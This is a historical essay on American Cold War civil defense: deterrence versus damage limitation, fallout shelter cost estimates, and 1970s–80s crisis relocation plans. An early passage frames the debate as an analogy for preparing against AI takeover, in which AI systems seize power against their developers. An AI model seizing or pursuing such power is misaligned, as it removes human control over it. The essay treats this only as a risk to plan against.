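# Cold War civil defense and damage limitation versus preventing nuclear war, and the comparison with AI takeover

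## What was the choice between surviving a nuclear war and preventing one?

From 1950 to the mid-1980s, American presidents, legislators and scientists argued over how to guard against a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. The government could try to make war less likely, chiefly by threatening retaliation and negotiating limits on weapons. It could also try to make war less deadly by sheltering or moving the population, shooting down incoming bombers and missiles, or destroying Soviet weapons before they were launched. With a limited budget, the government had to decide whether to spend each additional dollar on lowering the chance of a catastrophe or on reducing the loss if one occurred.

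In December 1964, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara gave President Johnson cost estimates for the alternatives in *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*. Another 200 Minuteman II intercontinental missiles would cost $1.3 billion over five years. A new force of 200 bombers would cost $8.9 billion to $11.5 billion. Fallout shelters for the entire population would cost $5.2 billion. Nike-X, a system for shooting down missiles, would cost $8 billion to $24 billion, depending on the radars installed and the cities covered.

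People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now ask the same question about AI takeover, in which AI systems seize effectively all power from people, against their developers' intentions. They can fund only work to prevent a takeover, or also fund post-takeover harm limitation, which is work done beforehand to leave people better off if a takeover happens.

In the nuclear debate, damage limitation meant any measure to reduce deaths and destruction if war happened. Civil defense was the part that protected people where they were or evacuated them, without intercepting or destroying weapons. Prevention meant measures to make war less likely.

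### What a nuclear attack does

A nuclear explosion kills by blast, heat and radiation, which reach very different distances. *Background of Civil Defense and Current Damage Limiting Studies* (Romm, 1966) gives figures for a five-megaton weapon, which releases as much energy as five million tons of TNT. Joseph Romm was a civil defense official arguing for shelters, so his estimates of who would survive deserve more caution than his account of the physical effects.

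If a five-megaton weapon explodes at or near the ground, the blast kills almost everyone within three miles. About 60 percent of people survive the blast between three and five miles away, and about 95 percent survive it between five and seven miles away. The heat can set newspaper alight nine miles away, so fires start where the blast kills almost nobody.

These distances grow more slowly than a weapon's energy. Moderate blast damage reaches about seven miles from a five-megaton explosion and about eleven miles from a 20-megaton one. Four times the energy multiplies the radius by only about 1.6, the cube root of four, because the energy spreads through a volume. An attacker therefore does more damage with several medium weapons than with one huge one. Four separate five-megaton explosions would cause at least moderate damage across about 615 square miles, compared with about 380 for a single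 20-megaton explosion.

Fallout is radioactive dust from an explosion near the ground, which the wind carries far beyond the blast. Romm assumed a 25-mile-an-hour wind and a weapon that drew half its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. The fallout from five megatons would then stretch 350 miles downwind and up to 75 miles across. A dose of 450 roentgens, a unit of exposure to radiation, would kill about half of healthy adults. At 200 roentgens, most people would be too sick to work, but few would die. Romm admitted that doctors had agreed on these thresholds with very little evidence, most of it from Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

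Radiation from fallout fades quickly at first. As a rule of thumb, its intensity falls by 90 percent for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. After seven hours it is a tenth of its level at one hour, after two days a hundredth, and after two weeks a thousandth. Civil defense planners therefore thought in terms of a two-week stay in shelter. They rated a shelter by its protection factor, the radiation outside divided by the radiation inside. With a protection factor of 40, people inside would receive 450 roentgens when the dose outside was 18,000.

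In one heavy simulated attack on cities, industry and military bases, 90 percent of the country's land escaped blast damage, but about three-quarters of it received dangerous or lethal fallout. Planners also could not know which areas would be spared. When they reran another simulated attack with the winds of a fall day instead of a spring day, the fallout landed in different places, and the two fallout areas together covered nearly the whole country.

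The first civil defense plans took no account of this because planners expected atomic bombs of the Hiroshima type, carried by aircraft. *American Civil Defense 1945-1984* (Blanchard, 1985), a history by a planner at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), traces how hydrogen bombs upset those plans twice in a few months. After the Soviet Union exploded a hydrogen weapon in 1953, Val Peterson, the head of federal civil defense, concluded that cities were doomed and that people would have to leave them. Then the American Bravo test in March 1954 showed that lethal fallout could cover thousands of square miles, so people fleeing a city might drive into it. Until then, officials had thought fallout was local and not deadly.

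Intercontinental missiles left too little time to evacuate a city after a warning. They could fly between the Soviet Union and the United States in about half an hour, while bombers needed hours. Missiles also made the fighters and anti-aircraft batteries that the United States had bought during the 1950s less useful. As McNamara told Johnson, an attacker could use missiles to target any area defended only against bombers, or the bomber defenses themselves.

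### The means of prevention and the means of damage limitation

A first strike is an attack that opens a nuclear war, and a second strike is the retaliation by whatever forces survive it. The United States relied mainly on deterrence to prevent nuclear war. The threat of a second strike was meant to keep Soviet leaders from attacking by making them expect ruinous punishment however well their attack went. McNamara called the capacity this required "assured destruction", which his *Mutual Deterrence* speech defined as the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing a surprise first strike.

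McNamara conceded in the 1964 memorandum that nobody could say precisely how much damage would be unacceptable. He thought it reasonable to assume that killing 55 million people, about a quarter of the Soviet population, and destroying more than two-thirds of Soviet industry would be enough. The other means of prevention was arms control, in which the two governments agreed to limit the weapons each could build or deploy.

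Damage limitation had four main instruments, and the weapons would meet them at different points on their way to the target.

- Counterforce means attacks on an enemy's nuclear weapons and bases, as opposed to cities and industry. In McNamara's "No Cities" speech of June 1962 he made the destruction of enemy forces, and not of civilians, the aim if war came. Counterforce saves American lives only when it destroys weapons that the enemy has yet to launch. McNamara reckoned that missiles would do this best if the Soviet Union held back its attack on American cities for an hour or more. Bombers would help only if it waited eight hours or more.
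- Missile and bomber defense destroys weapons in flight. Interceptors that guard a wide area engage them on the way, and others wait near the targets.
- Evacuation moves people out of the places that weapons are likely to hit. Crisis relocation, the American plan of the 1970s and 1980s, would have moved them during a crisis, before any attack.
- Shelters protect the people who are still within reach of the blast or the fallout when weapons explode.

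McNamara likened such a combination of defenses to a "series of filters or sieves", each removing some of the destructive power that had passed through the one before. A defender who relied on only one defense invited the enemy to go around it. The enemy could also counter any of these defenses by building more weapons, and the Department of Defense's *Damage Limiting* (1964) and other studies that year examined what that would cost. The usual measure is the cost-exchange ratio, which divides what the defender must spend to hold survival at a given level by what the attacker spends to lower it.

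The budgets for deterring the Soviet Union and for surviving a war with it overlapped. In a 1964 memorandum, McNamara assigned some of the land-based missiles, submarine missiles and bombers to assured destruction and counted the rest toward damage limitation. A missile's purpose depends on its target, which an officer can change. Two years later, in the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* on the budget for fiscal year 1968, he observed that a country that sought only assured destruction would still acquire a substantial ability to limit damage.

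The overlap also affected how each side saw the other. McNamara believed that Soviet planners viewed American forces as a possible first-strike threat, just as American planners viewed Soviet forces. An American missile that could destroy a Soviet missile in its silo limited damage to American cities, but that same ability gave Soviet leaders a motive to fire first if war seemed close. Much of the later argument over damage limitation concerned whether it would weaken crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first when war seems near.

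Governments sometimes had to give up one aim to pursue the other. The SALT I agreements of 1972, the first to limit American and Soviet strategic weapons, restricted missile defense in both countries. According to Blanchard, several negotiators later explained that each side was in effect agreeing to leave the other's ability to retaliate intact.

### Expected loss

A simple formula puts prevention and damage limitation on one scale. Expected loss is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the loss if it happens:

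expected loss = p × L

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nuclear war has a 10 percent chance of happening over some period and would kill 100 million people. The expected loss is 0.10 × 100 million, or 10 million deaths. A treaty that halves the chance to 5 percent cuts the expected loss to 5 million. Shelters that reduce the deaths in a war to 70 million cut it to 7 million. But if the shelters also made leaders more willing to risk war, some of that gain would be lost. If the chance of war rose above about 14.3 percent, expected deaths would be higher than without shelters.

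President Kennedy gave a reason for working on L even with a strong deterrent in place. In a message to Congress in May 1961, which Blanchard reprinted, he granted that civil defense could not deter an attack. But he argued that deterrence assumes rational calculation by rational leaders, and offers no protection against an accident, a misjudgment or an irrational attack. He presented civil defense as "insurance for the civilian population in the event of such a miscalculation." In the formula's terms, no deterrent brings p to zero. This reasoning does not determine how large a civil defense program should be, and Blanchard noted that later administrations used it to justify far smaller ones.

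### The agencies and the main events

Responsibility for civil defense changed hands often. President Truman created the Federal Civil Defense Administration in December 1950, during the Korean War and a little over a year after the first Soviet atomic test (*Fear of Fallout*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2014). *Our Missing Shield* (Yoshpe, 1981) lists its successors: the Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization from 1958, the Office of Civil Defense from 1961, the Defense Civil Preparedness Agency from 1972, and FEMA from 1979.

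*Federal Civil Defense Organization* (Gessert, Jordan and Tashjean, 1965) attributes the 1958 and 1961 reorganizations of civil defense to hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles, shifting strategic doctrine, and dissatisfaction with the program's progress. The 1958 reorganization combined civil defense with the office that planned how to mobilize the economy for war, and made the federal government jointly responsible for work that Congress had originally left mainly to the states. The 1961 reorganization moved civil defense into the Department of Defense, where it could draw on military engineers, supplies and communications.

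The main events of the period were these:

- December 1950: Truman created the Federal Civil Defense Administration, and Congress soon gave it legal authority in the Federal Civil Defense Act of 1950.
- March 1954: The Bravo test revealed the reach of fallout.
- August 1957: The Soviet Union fired the first successful intercontinental missile.
- November 1957: The Gaither Committee, a panel advising President Eisenhower, recommended spending $25 billion on fallout shelters. Eisenhower declined to sponsor the program.
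- July 1961: Kennedy moved civil defense into the Pentagon and, in a speech on the crisis over Berlin, urged families to prepare, which set off a boom in private shelters.
- October 1962: The Cuban Missile Crisis brought the two countries to the brink of nuclear war. Shortly afterward Kennedy ordered faster marking and stocking of public shelters.
- March 1964: A Senate subcommittee shelved a bill to subsidize shelters, and the Pentagon transferred civil defense to the Army.
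- May 1972: President Nixon signed the SALT I agreements in Moscow.
- 1975: James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, directed civil defense officials to begin planning for crisis relocation.
- 1982: The Reagan administration proposed a seven-year civil defense program, costing about $4.2 billion, that relied heavily on crisis relocation.
- 1985: The administration asked Congress to cut civil defense spending by about a third.

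Crisis relocation faded over several years. FEMA's director, Louis Giuffrida, presented a reduced request of $119 million in 1985 and blamed the cut on the federal deficit, in testimony printed in the House Committee on Appropriations' *Department of Housing and Urban Development-Independent Agencies Appropriations for 1986* (1985). Brian Green, an analyst who opposed the cut, wrote in the Heritage Foundation's *Is Ronald Reagan Abandoning Civil Defense?* (1985) that it had apparently ended crisis relocation in practice. By May 1986, Congress had limited or scrapped several civil defense programs, including relocation planning, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Civil Defense* (1986).

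That same month, Stars and Stripes (1986) reported a FEMA official as saying that the agency would not abandon mass evacuation entirely, although it now thought smaller, more accurate Soviet weapons would often make it wiser to stay put. Some of the plans remained in place after the program ended. As late as June 1990, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, federal planners expected to send 45,400 residents of Fairfax County, Virginia, to a rural county in West Virginia, a five-hour drive away, with their own tents and food.

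## How many lives could fallout shelters have saved, and at what cost?

Fallout shelters were the cheapest large-scale way American planners found to save lives in a nuclear war. In 1964, Pentagon analysts estimated that shelters for everyone would cost $5 billion to $6 billion and save 40 million to 60 million lives in a large Soviet attack. In their main example, about 100 million Americans would still have died. Much of the debate over shelters was about whether this outcome justified the cost.

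### The case for shelters, and Eisenhower's reply

RAND's *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958), from a research institute that worked under contract to the Air Force, gave two reasons for protecting civilians. Shelters and related measures might reduce the damage from a nuclear attack enough to give the United States a reasonable chance of surviving as a nation, and they might give the government more freedom in peacetime foreign policy. In *Some Specific Suggestions for Achieving Early Non-Military Defense Capabilities* (1958), Herman Kahn, a RAND physicist who became the best-known advocate of shelters, proposed starting small, with a program of about $500 million.

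Kahn also made a blunter argument to a congressional subcommittee in 1961: "It is better to have 20 million dead than 40 million dead." He observed that many people found the sentence revolting but had to concede that 40 million dead was worse than 20 million (House Committee on Government Operations, *New Civil Defense Program*, 1961).

The Gaither Committee's 1957 report, which appears in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976), gave the highest priority to protecting American bombers and missiles so that they could retaliate. The committee reasoned that preventing war would do the most to protect people in cities, and it ranked shelters and air defense one step lower. In its middle case, 2,500 megatons landed on a mixture of cities and military targets, and about half of an unprotected population became casualties. Fallout shelters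 for everyone would prevent nearly half of those casualties, at a cost of about $25 billion. The committee found no other defense likely to save more lives for the same money.

Blast shelters might reduce casualties to about 10 percent of the population, but they would cost another $20 billion to $30 billion. The committee thought engineers knew too little to design a national system, and it advised research before any construction.

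Leo Hoegh, the head of federal civil defense, argued for fallout shelters before the National Security Council in January 1958. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council*, he said the program would cost $22.5 billion, or $125 a person, about what a driver paid for a year's car insurance, and might save 50 million people.

Eisenhower doubted that saving lives with shelters would save the country. He said that anyone who used such figures was talking about the complete destruction of the United States, and that damage on the projected scale would paralyze the country and leave no reason for shelters. He thought shelters might help if air defenses first reduced the damage to "manageable proportions." Vice President Nixon asked the Council to suppose that 40 million people would die with shelters and 60 million without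 them, and said that the United States would be finished if 40 million died.

Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, disagreed. He wanted the main emphasis to stay on deterrence, but argued that war might come anyway and that survival would then depend on protection against radiation. The Council declined to start a national program, though it accepted fallout shelter as a principle of civil defense policy. In March it approved research and a limited number of prototypes, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on that meeting.

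Kahn and Nixon reasoned from similar numbers and reached opposite conclusions. Kahn counted every life saved as a gain, however many other people died. Nixon and Eisenhower believed that beyond some number of deaths the United States would cease to function as a society, so additional survivors would change little. They disagreed with Kahn about how to measure L in the formula for expected loss. If shelters reduced deaths from 60 million to 40 million, they would remove a third of the loss when L is the number of deaths, but none of it when L is the end of the nation and the nation ends at 30 million deaths. Nobody at the meeting knew where that threshold was, and Eisenhower wanted the follow-up studies to examine how large a disaster would be manageable.

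Hoegh had also argued that shelters would help deter an attack. Kennedy rejected that argument in *Urgent National Needs* (1961), his message presenting shelters as insurance. He told Congress that civil defense could not substitute for a strong enough retaliatory force, and that a country with such a force did not need civil defense as a deterrent. He also warned that civil defense would not be cheap and could not guarantee protection against blast. He proposed to find shelter space in existing buildings, put shelters in new federal ones, and offer matching grants for others. He said each citizen and community would have to decide whether the insurance was worth its price.

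### How a fallout shelter works

Fallout gives off gamma rays, which pass easily through clothing and thin walls. Heavy material absorbs them, so a fallout shelter puts a mass of earth, brick or concrete between people and the dust outside.

A shelter does most of its work in the first two days. The rule of thumb for how fast fallout fades corresponds roughly to this formula, where R₁ is the intensity one hour after the explosion and t is the number of hours since:

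intensity at time t = R₁ × t^(−1.2)

The dose is the intensity added up over time. Suppose fallout arrives one hour after the explosion, when its intensity is 1,000 roentgens an hour. A person in the open would receive about 2,700 roentgens by the end of the second day and about 3,400 by the end of two weeks.

A protection factor divides that dose. In their January 1964 study, the Department of Defense analysts estimated the country's existing protection factor at 4.2. People with that protection would receive about 820 roentgens over the two weeks in this example, and most would die. The analysts assigned a minimal shelter program a factor of 10, which would reduce the dose to about 340 roentgens, enough to make people seriously ill and kill some. The full program's factor of 35.7 would reduce it to about 96 roentgens, less than half the dose that makes most people too sick to work.

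The example also shows why scientists disputed the two-week stay. After two weeks, radiation outdoors would still be a little under one roentgen an hour. Someone who then lived in the open for ten weeks would receive about 470 more roentgens, although a dose does less harm when it is spread over time. Time magazine reported in early 1962 that many scientists thought people might have to stay sheltered for one to three months. Some thought seven months might be necessary, particularly where several bombs had fallen in one area.

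A fallout shelter protects much less against blast, because walls that absorb gamma rays may still collapse. Engineers measure blast by overpressure, the pressure above normal atmospheric pressure, in pounds per square inch (psi). The Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964) rates a fallout shelter at 4 psi, at which 95 percent of the occupants would survive. At 10 psi, half would die. The strongest blast shelters in the study have a rating of 100 psi.

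People also have more time to reach a fallout shelter than a blast shelter, which protects only those who are inside before the explosion. The Gaither Committee estimated that people who survived the blast would have one to five hours to reach a fallout shelter.

### What the Pentagon calculated in 1964

The January study compared five levels of civil defense for 1970, with an expected population of 210 million. In its main example, 400 Soviet missiles hit American cities, each carrying a five-megaton warhead that explodes at ground level. Another 5,000 megatons strike military targets. The analysts gave their results as percentages of the population. The last two columns of this table were calculated from those figures by subtraction and division.

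| Program | Total cost | Survivors | Lives added by this step | Cost per added life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 63 million (30%) | – | – |
| 70 million fallout shelter spaces | $0.07 billion | 80 million (38%) | 16.8 million | $4 |
| 230 million fallout shelter spaces | $5.8 billion | 109 million (52%) | 29.4 million | $195 |
| Fallout shelters, with blast shelters in the 22 largest urban areas | $16.2 billion | 122 million (58%) | 12.6 million | $825 |
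| Fallout shelters, with blast shelters in the 100 largest urban areas | $22.4 billion | 126 million (60%) | 4.2 million | $1,480 |

The final life saved costs more than 350 times as much as the first. The analysts' figures rise far more gently because they divided each program's total cost by its total gain. For the largest program, this gave an average of $0.75 billion for each percentage point of the population saved. But expanding from the $16.2 billion program to the largest one would cost another $6.2 billion and save two more points, at $3.1 billion each. Because of rounding, the true gain from that step could be from about one point to three, so each added life would cost between roughly $1,000 and $3,000.

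At a dollar a space, the smallest program almost certainly did not include new construction. It resembles the plan McNamara described to Congress in 1961 to find, mark and stock 50 million spaces in existing buildings. The survey would cost $93 million and the supplies about $99 million. McNamara expected the spaces to save at least 10 million to 15 million lives, or $13 to $19 per life. The House Committee on Government Operations supported the plan but called this arithmetic "extremely loose" and noted that other estimates ranged from 5 million to 35 million lives.

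All these prices assume the war happens. If its probability were 10 percent, the step to full fallout shelters would cost $1,950, not $195, for each life the government could expect to save.

With the $5.8 billion program of full fallout shelters, the Soviet Union would also need to aim 450 missiles at cities to kill half the population, compared with 100 if there were no civil defense. But shelters would not protect industry, and only 37 percent of manufacturing would survive the 400-missile attack with or without them. Partly for this reason, the analysts preferred to spend any money beyond $5.8 billion on missile and bomber defenses, which they expected to save about as many people as blast shelters would, while also protecting some factories.

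In September 1964, a second study for the same Pentagon office reexamined these results with new data from the armed services and the Office of Civil Defense. It estimated that 240 million fallout shelter spaces would cost $5.2 billion, or about $22 a space, compared with Hoegh's $125 a person in 1958. The earlier estimates had included more than $10 billion of equipment and supplies, which accounts for part of the difference. Of the $5.2 billion, the federal government would pay $2.9 billion, and states, localities and private citizens would pay the rest.

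The September analysts found that full fallout shelters would save between 20 and 30 percent of the population across a wide range of attacks. The share who would still die depended on the attack. If 6,400 megatons hit military targets and the Soviet Union avoided cities, 30 percent of Americans would die without shelters and 10 percent with them. If 2,000 megatons hit only cities, 53 percent would die without shelters and 33 percent with them. Shelters would save about 42 million people in either war, preventing two-thirds of the deaths from the attack on military targets but less than two-fifths of those from the attack on cities.

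These results give Eisenhower's objection some support, but only for the heaviest attacks. He had told the Council that there was no use talking about recuperation after 100 million casualties. In the January study's 400-missile attack, 101 million people would die even with full fallout shelters. In the attack on military targets, the shelters would reduce deaths from 63 million to 21 million, and even someone who shared Nixon's view might then see a country worth saving.

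### Warning, fire and a determined attacker

Blast shelters depended heavily on people getting inside in time. The September analysts priced a system for 100 cities at $43.1 billion, with 100-psi shelters in city centers and 30-psi shelters in the suburbs. If people filled 90 percent of the spaces instead of 50 percent, another 10 percent of the population, or 21 million people, would survive. Extending blast shelters from 23 cities to 100, for about $12 billion, would save only another 4 to 5 percent, about half as many.

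The warning system of the time gave little reason to expect 90 percent occupancy. McNamara told Congress in 1961 that outdoor sirens had serious drawbacks, since people are usually indoors and might not hear them. The government was testing an alarm that would plug into household sockets and sound when signaled over the power lines. But missiles would take only half an hour to arrive, so even a working alarm would leave many people too little time to reach shelter. The September analysts listed doubts about occupancy among their reasons for preferring missile defense to blast shelters.

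Fallout shelters needed less warning, but the estimates for them still assumed that 90 percent of the population would find good protection. Critics pointed out that the best existing spaces were in downtown buildings, where blast and fire were most likely to kill the occupants. A night attack would also catch many workers at home, far from those buildings. The House committee replied that the Soviet Union might not have enough weapons for every city, might attack only military bases, or might miss. Gordon Gray, the director of the Office of Defense Mobilization, had also told the Council in 1958 that nobody knew whether people would stay two weeks in a space of 10 to 20 square feet each.

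Fire is the most serious omission from the January estimates. The analysts concentrated on blast and fallout and left out explosions at high altitude, which would spread heat more widely. Time reported that a 50-megaton explosion could ignite frame houses up to 60 miles away, and that people in basement shelters might burn, suffocate or die when the houses fell on them. Scientists also feared that many fires could merge into a fire storm and draw the oxygen out of a large area, but no one could be certain. Accounting more fully for fire would probably have lowered the estimated number of survivors, and could also have lowered the number saved by shelters.

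Soviet planners could also choose an attack that made shelters less useful. In the January study they aim at factories, which kills many people but is not designed to kill as many as possible. The September analysts tested some alternatives:

- If the Soviet Union delivered the same total megatonnage in one-megaton weapons instead of ten-megaton ones, about 5 percent fewer of the population would survive, even with full fallout shelters.
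- If it designed a 10,000-megaton attack to crush 100-psi blast shelters, and people had filled 90 percent of them, survival would again fall by about 5 percent.

Each change would kill about 10 million more people, which would reduce the benefit of a shelter program but not eliminate it. Exploding the weapons high in the air might reduce the benefit more. Both studies assumed that the weapons aimed at cities would explode at ground level, which produces the fallout that the shelters guard against. Air bursts would eliminate most of that fallout but cause blast damage over a wider area. Fallout shelters would then save far fewer people than the studies estimated, though fewer people would need protection from fallout.

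A larger Soviet arsenal could make shelters less effective in the longer term. The Gaither Committee expected that from the early 1970s each side might be able to destroy nearly all of the other's urban population, even in blast shelters. Rural people would still need protection from fallout.

Some critics rejected fallout shelters entirely. Seymour Melman, an engineer at Columbia University, told Time that shelters could not protect anyone. The biologist Barry Commoner said that the enemy could negate any American defense. Rodion Malinovsky, the Soviet defense minister, called shelters "coffins and tombs prepared in advance." The House committee answered that this "futility school" imagined the worst possible attack, in which the Soviets had unlimited striking power and hit every conceivable target.

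The committee's argument about fallout was stronger than Melman's. Tens of millions of people would have been beyond the lethal blast but in the path of lethal fallout, and thick walls would have kept many of them alive. Melman's claim is too strong unless fire or later hardship would have killed those survivors anyway.

Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought a shelter program prudent but feared that basement and backyard shelters would be obsolete before Americans had built them across the country. This was a good argument against blast shelters. The Joint Committee on Defense Production noted that by 1976, more accurate and powerful weapons meant new blast shelters would have to withstand far higher pressures than in 1957. The argument applied less to fallout shelters, because a concrete wall absorbs gamma rays equally well whether a bomber or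 a missile delivered the weapon.

### Countries that built shelters

Congress never paid for the full American program, but several European governments were already building shelters when Eisenhower's advisers were debating it. Hoegh told the Council that Denmark was sheltering a quarter of its urban population, and that France planned blast shelters in likely target areas and fallout shelters elsewhere. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, suspected that the Europeans were building Second World War-type shelters, which would not meet the nuclear threat.

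Switzerland and Finland went much further. Swiss law has required shelter space in new buildings since the 1960s, and the country now has about nine million places, roughly one for each resident. Finland, which requires shelters in large new buildings, has places for about 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people. Both countries added shelters over decades as part of ordinary construction, and builders and owners paid much of the cost.

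Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 revived interest in shelters elsewhere in Europe. In January 2025, the Norwegian government proposed requiring shelters in large new buildings again, a rule Norway had dropped in 1998. In June 2025, the head of Germany's civil protection office called for a million shelter places as quickly as possible. Like McNamara in 1961, he wanted to start with existing spaces, such as tunnels, underground stations, parking garages and basements.

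## Could cities have been evacuated before an attack?

American planners calculated that moving people out of cities could double the number who survived a large Soviet attack, if the government had several days to do it. Evacuation also cost far less in peacetime than shelters, because most of the work would wait for a crisis. But by late 1983, only 5 of the country's 30 most populous target areas had even a basic plan.

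### Why planners returned to evacuation

The evacuation plans of the 1950s relied on detecting bombers already on their way, which left perhaps eight to twelve hours. Some were crude, such as one Blanchard describes in which evacuees would dig trenches along the highways and shelter in them under tarpaper if an attack came. Intercontinental missiles ended this kind of planning.

Satellites helped revive the idea of evacuating cities. Jiri Nehnevajsa, a sociologist who surveyed public opinion for the civil defense agency, explained in *Crisis Relocation* (1975) that the United States could now expect to see an enemy preparing for war two or three days ahead. Soviet caution during the Cuban Missile Crisis had also persuaded many experts that a nuclear war would grow out of a worsening crisis rather than begin with a surprise attack. The government might then have time to empty the cities before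 anyone launched a missile.

The Soviet Union already had detailed plans to evacuate its cities when Schlesinger ordered American planning in 1975. According to Blanchard, Schlesinger gave two reasons for the order. The United States should be able to evacuate its cities if Soviet leaders evacuated theirs to intimidate it, and to reduce deaths if an attack seemed imminent.

Relocation was also cheaper than building blast shelters, which would have cost tens of billions of dollars. Sullivan, Heller and Aldridge (1978), in *Candidate U.S. Civil Defense Programs*, a study for the civil defense agency, judged relocation the best way to save at least half to two-thirds of Americans on a modest budget. It would have required about three times what was then being spent on civil defense, which was $82.5 million in fiscal year 1977.

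### How crisis relocation would have worked

FEMA identified about 400 "risk areas" that a large attack would probably hit. They included 63 areas around missile fields, bomber bases and submarine ports, some 250 metropolitan areas, and about 100 other military and economic sites, according to *The Federal Emergency Management Agency's Plan For Revitalizing U.S. Civil Defense* (1984), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office. About 145 million people, two-thirds of the population, lived in these areas. Planners paired each risk area with nearby "host areas", mostly small towns and countryside.

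Plattsburgh, New York, a city of 21,074 people next to an Air Force base, had one of the finished evacuation plans. The journalist Ed Zuckerman worked through the plan in *The Last Picture Show* (1982).

The process would begin with a crisis, such as American and Soviet troops fighting in Europe. If satellites showed Soviet cities emptying, the president could order an American evacuation, and governors would pass on the instructions. FEMA assumed that Americans would then have three to seven days before an attack. It reasoned that Soviet leaders would need at least a week to evacuate their own cities, and would not strike while their people were still exposed to retaliation.

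Plattsburgh residents could find their evacuation instructions in the telephone directory. Those south of the Saranac River were to drive along three highways to Dannemora, a small town about 15 miles to the west. At St. Joseph's Grade School, officials would assign them a place in a school, church or other public building. They were to bring food, tools, work clothes, soap, toilet paper, credit cards and their wills, and leave their pets behind.

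In larger cities, planners hoped to move people in groups that already had leaders. *Reception/care planning for crisis relocation*, a 1975 report, recommended sending whole companies and institutions, with their workers' families, to places chosen in advance. Police officers and other essential workers would commute back to the city in shifts.

Host areas would have been very crowded. If 80 percent of the people in risk areas had left, about 116 million evacuees would have arrived in places where some 75 million people lived, about three for every two residents. FEMA had prepared sample press releases to ask residents to offer their spare beds.

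Evacuees would be farther from the blast, but also farther from the downtown buildings that offered the best fallout protection. Some would have to pile earth against the walls of public buildings, and others would have to dig their own shelters. Sullivan and colleagues cited field tests in which an average family built a shelter within hours, with a fallout protection factor above 300 and the strength to withstand a blast of 15 psi.

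Materials were a more serious problem than labor. The Center for Defense Information, a research group critical of the plan, estimated in *President Reagan's Civil Defense Program* (1982) that every 10,000 people would need 300,000 to 500,000 logs. FEMA's designs also relied on families to bring construction materials and at least two weeks of food and water, which would not fit in a family car.

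FEMA had drafted two press releases for the end of the evacuation. In one, the governor announced that negotiations had improved and people could go home. In the other, he announced that the country was at war and that nuclear weapons had already exploded in several states.

### What the survival estimates assumed

FEMA expected about 80 percent of Americans to survive the initial attack with relocation, compared with about 40 percent under existing civil defense. Sullivan and colleagues had reached similar results for a hypothetical Soviet attack in the mid-1980s on military bases, industry and people. This table applies their percentages to their assumed population of 220 million.

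| Civil defense | Survivors if the attacker ignores evacuees | Survivors if the attacker targets evacuees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% (44 million) | – |
| People stay and use the best existing shelters | 38% (84 million) | – |
| People move to farms and hamlets, with fallout protection | 87% (191 million) | 71% (156 million) |
| People move less widely, with 15-psi blast shelters in host areas | 91% (200 million) | 80% (176 million) |
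| People stay, with 100-psi blast shelters in all populated areas | 90% (198 million) | – |

Evacuating city residents to the countryside would have saved almost as many people as a national system of blast shelters, if the Soviet Union did not target the evacuees.

The analysts assumed that 80 percent of people in risk areas would leave, 6 percent would be essential workers, and 14 percent would refuse to go or be unable to. The last figure may have been too low for the biggest cities, where Nehnevajsa estimated from a 1972 survey that 16 to 30 percent of residents might not go. Nationally, the share of people who thought evacuation desirable had fallen from 81 percent in 1963 to 58 percent.

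Sullivan and colleagues also left out deaths from fire, which they expected to be few, deaths from hunger and disease in the following months, and the effects of smoke on the climate, which scientists had not yet studied. They warned that relocation might be only half as effective without supporting systems such as fallout shelters in host areas, radiation monitoring, emergency broadcasts and water supplies. If that meant halving the gain in survival over staying put, the survival rate would fall from 87 percent to about 62 percent.

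### The Reagan program and the 1984 review

In 1982, FEMA proposed a seven-year, $4.2 billion program to have plans and equipment for relocation in place by the end of 1989. FEMA estimated that if war came, the program would save another 40 percent of the population, or almost 90 million people, which works out to less than $50 each. In the January 1964 study, each additional life saved by full fallout shelters would have cost about four times as much, even before adjusting for inflation.

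Relocation looked cheap partly because the $4.2 billion budget covered preparations but not the evacuation itself. Drawing up the plans would cost $308 million, or about $2 for each person in a risk area, and food, water and medical supplies for shelters would cost $1.17 billion. The budget also left out blast shelters for the 4 million essential workers who would return to the cities. FEMA's preliminary estimate for these shelters was $3.6 billion to $6 billion. The Center for Defense Information reported that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the president's budget office had reservations about the program because it might cost more than $10 billion.

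Congress gave FEMA much less than it requested, providing $148 million of $252 million for fiscal year 1983 and $169 million of $254 million for 1984. The House Committee on Appropriations favored more civil defense in general, but wrote that it "does not believe that the 'crisis relocation' plan will work." Congress gave no money in either year for marking or stocking shelters or for supplying ventilation kits.

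GAO reviewed the parts of the program that accounted for about three-quarters of its cost. By the end of fiscal year 1983, planners had completed 1,489 of the 3,135 basic plans that FEMA considered necessary, which covered how to move and receive people. FEMA would then need "enhanced" plans for keeping food, medicine and essential services flowing to the host areas, but it had completed none of these and had not finished the guidance for writing them.

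The basic plans also covered the wrong places for saving the most lives. FEMA had told states to begin with the areas around strategic bases, the most likely first targets, and states tended to choose smaller and easier places. Most of the 30 most populous risk areas, which together had about 84 million people, had to wait.

Even finished plans might have failed. Virginia had assigned counties to receive evacuees from Maryland and Washington, D.C., but the three governments had hardly coordinated. State planners feared the Pentagon would close some of the interstate highways evacuees were supposed to use. Local officials did little to turn the plans into working procedures, and generally cared more about floods and industrial accidents.

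GAO concluded that nobody yet knew whether relocation was feasible or what it would cost. It recommended that FEMA monitor local preparations, and suggested that Congress consider having a few places complete every part of the program as a test. GAO did not evaluate FEMA's underlying assumptions, so its review neither supports nor refutes the claim that 80 percent of Americans would survive.

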